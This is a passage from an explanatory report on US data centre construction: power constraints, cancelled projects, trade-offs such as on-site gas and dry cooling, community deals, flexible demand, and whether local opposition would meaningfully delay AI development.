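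Equipment seems to be scarcer than money, at least for the largest companies. They planned to spend more than $800 billion on data centres and AI in 2026, according to Heatmap, and Data Center World reports that Nvidia has arranged for investment firms to raise over $500 billion more. But relying on outside investors makes the industry more vulnerable if those investors lose confidence, and developers with little cash may be unable to pay the deposits that equipment makers now demand.

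US developers also dropped 266 gigawatts of planned power generation and storage in 2025, equal to about a quarter of the country's existing generating capacity, according to Bisnow's *Nearly 2,000 U.S. Power Projects Nixed This Year* (2025). Clean energy made up 93% of the cancelled projects. Like the data centre totals, this figure should be read with caution because it probably includes many speculative projects. Even so, it is more than 50 times the data centre capacity cancelled that year because of local opposition.

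These limits can have political causes. Opposition to a power line or pipeline can be recorded in the statistics as a grid delay, and this might be true of much of the trouble in New Mexico. Political and physical causes therefore cannot be separated exactly.

### How companies respond

Companies can often satisfy one objection by making another worse.

| Response | Lowers | Can raise |
| --- | --- | --- |
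| On-site gas | Demand on the grid | Local air pollution, carbon emissions |
| Dry cooling | Water use at the site | Electricity use, water use at power plants |
| A move to another place | Effects on the first town | Effects on the second, and emissions if its grid is dirtier |
| Recycled water | Use of drinking water | Electricity for treatment |
| Flexible demand | Peak demand on the grid | Local pollution, if backup generators fill the gap |

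The developers of the New Mexico campus first applied to run gas turbines that would emit up to about 500 tons a year of nitrogen oxides, which irritate the lungs and help form smog. In April they switched to fuel cells, which convert gas to electricity without burning it, and aimed to cut those emissions by more than 90%, to about 37 tons a year.

Carbon emissions would remain high. The planned pipeline can carry 400,000 dekatherms of gas a day, and each dekatherm releases about 53 kilograms of carbon dioxide. At full use, the gas would emit roughly 7.7 million tonnes a year, about half of what Google's parent company reports for all its electricity before credit for clean power. The fuel cells would do very little for the climate, though neighbours worried about smog would have good reason to welcome them.

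A data center project can both relocate and use dry cooling, as Project Blue did when it moved outside Tucson's city limits and switched to air cooling. Moving a data center within PJM's region does not lower capacity prices. Building data centers abroad would spare American rivers and electricity customers, but the effect on emissions would depend on the other country's grid.

Some companies pay for things that towns want. Microsoft put $31 million into a water recycling plant in Quincy, Washington, and leases it to the city for $10 a year. Such a plant reduces demand for fresh water, which a donation to a school would not do. Bisnow's *'Playing Catch-Up'* describes a growing trade in winning over residents, in which consultants organise town meetings, ghostwrite articles and track local sentiment. In April, one firm began helping developers draft community benefit agreements. The federal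 law that President Trump signed in December will also pay for technical advice to local governments, which could help towns bargain with developers who know far more than they do.

Flexible demand could make the largest difference to the grid. A flexible data centre runs on batteries or postpones some of its computing during the few hours when electricity is scarcest, so the utility can serve it with fewer new plants and lines. Berkeley Lab's forecast of 148 gigawatts of connections in 2030 assumes that data centres use half of their connected capacity on average. If they used 60%, they could draw the same amount of electricity through about 123 gigawatts of connections. The difference of 25 gigawatts is more than twice the estimated capacity cancelled in the first nine months of 2026, though spare capacity in one region may not help a developer in another. Using connections more fully would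 not reduce total electricity use, and could increase it if companies filled the spare capacity with more servers.

### Whether slower building would slow AI

Some opponents of data centres want to slow AI itself, and backers of the national moratorium bill cite AI's risks as one of their reasons. Other campaigners are motivated by climate change. In an article summarised in BriefTea's *US data center projects worth $200 billion stalled*, the film director Adam McKay and Philip Eubanks, who runs the Climate Emergency Fund, argue that communities are winning. The fund has put half its money towards local groups. Gaus, an economist who follows the construction industry, also expects the backlash to cool the data centre market, but Knuhtsen and colleagues saw almost no effect on what would open in 2026.

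The cancellation estimates give a rough idea of the possible delay. If opposition removed 14% of new connections (the lowest figure for 2026 in the table) every year from 2024 to 2030, the United States would have about 133 gigawatts in 2030 instead of 148. At the forecast's growth rate of 22% a year, it would reach 148 about six months late. If every cancelled project had been real and none had moved elsewhere, the loss would be 54% of new connections a year and the delay would be nearly two and a half years.

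A delay in adding computing capacity would not necessarily delay the most advanced models by as much. Berkeley Lab assumes that training will take only about 20% of the power drawn by AI servers in 2030. A company short of computing could keep its training plans and instead raise prices or limit free use. Better chips and more efficient methods would also let it do more with the same power. But researchers need computing for experiments as well as for the final training run. A long shortage would force companies to choose between research and paying customers.

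A very large training run needs a lot of power at once, so losing a single campus might threaten it. But if companies can divide training between distant sites, opponents would have to stop many campuses to prevent such a run. In 2024 Epoch AI estimated that by 2030 one campus could supply 1 to 5 gigawatts for training, while a run spread across several US sites could draw on 2 to 45 gigawatts. It concluded that there would probably be enough power for a run about 10,000 times the size of GPT-4's.

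Opposition may also affect who builds AI more than how fast it advances. The largest companies own land in many places and can afford lawyers, deposits and gifts to towns. A smaller developer may have only one site and fail if it loses a vote. People who want to slow AI because they distrust large technology companies could therefore strengthen those companies.

The clearest evidence of a slowdown would be chips kept in storage because no approved building had power for them. Low vacancy rates are weaker evidence, since strong demand can fill buildings even when construction is going well. Researchers could also compare similar projects in counties that adopted moratoria and counties that narrowly rejected them, and check whether each developer built elsewhere. To connect any lost computing to AI progress, they would need to know which training runs or experiments companies postponed, and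 whether a lack of sites caused the delay.
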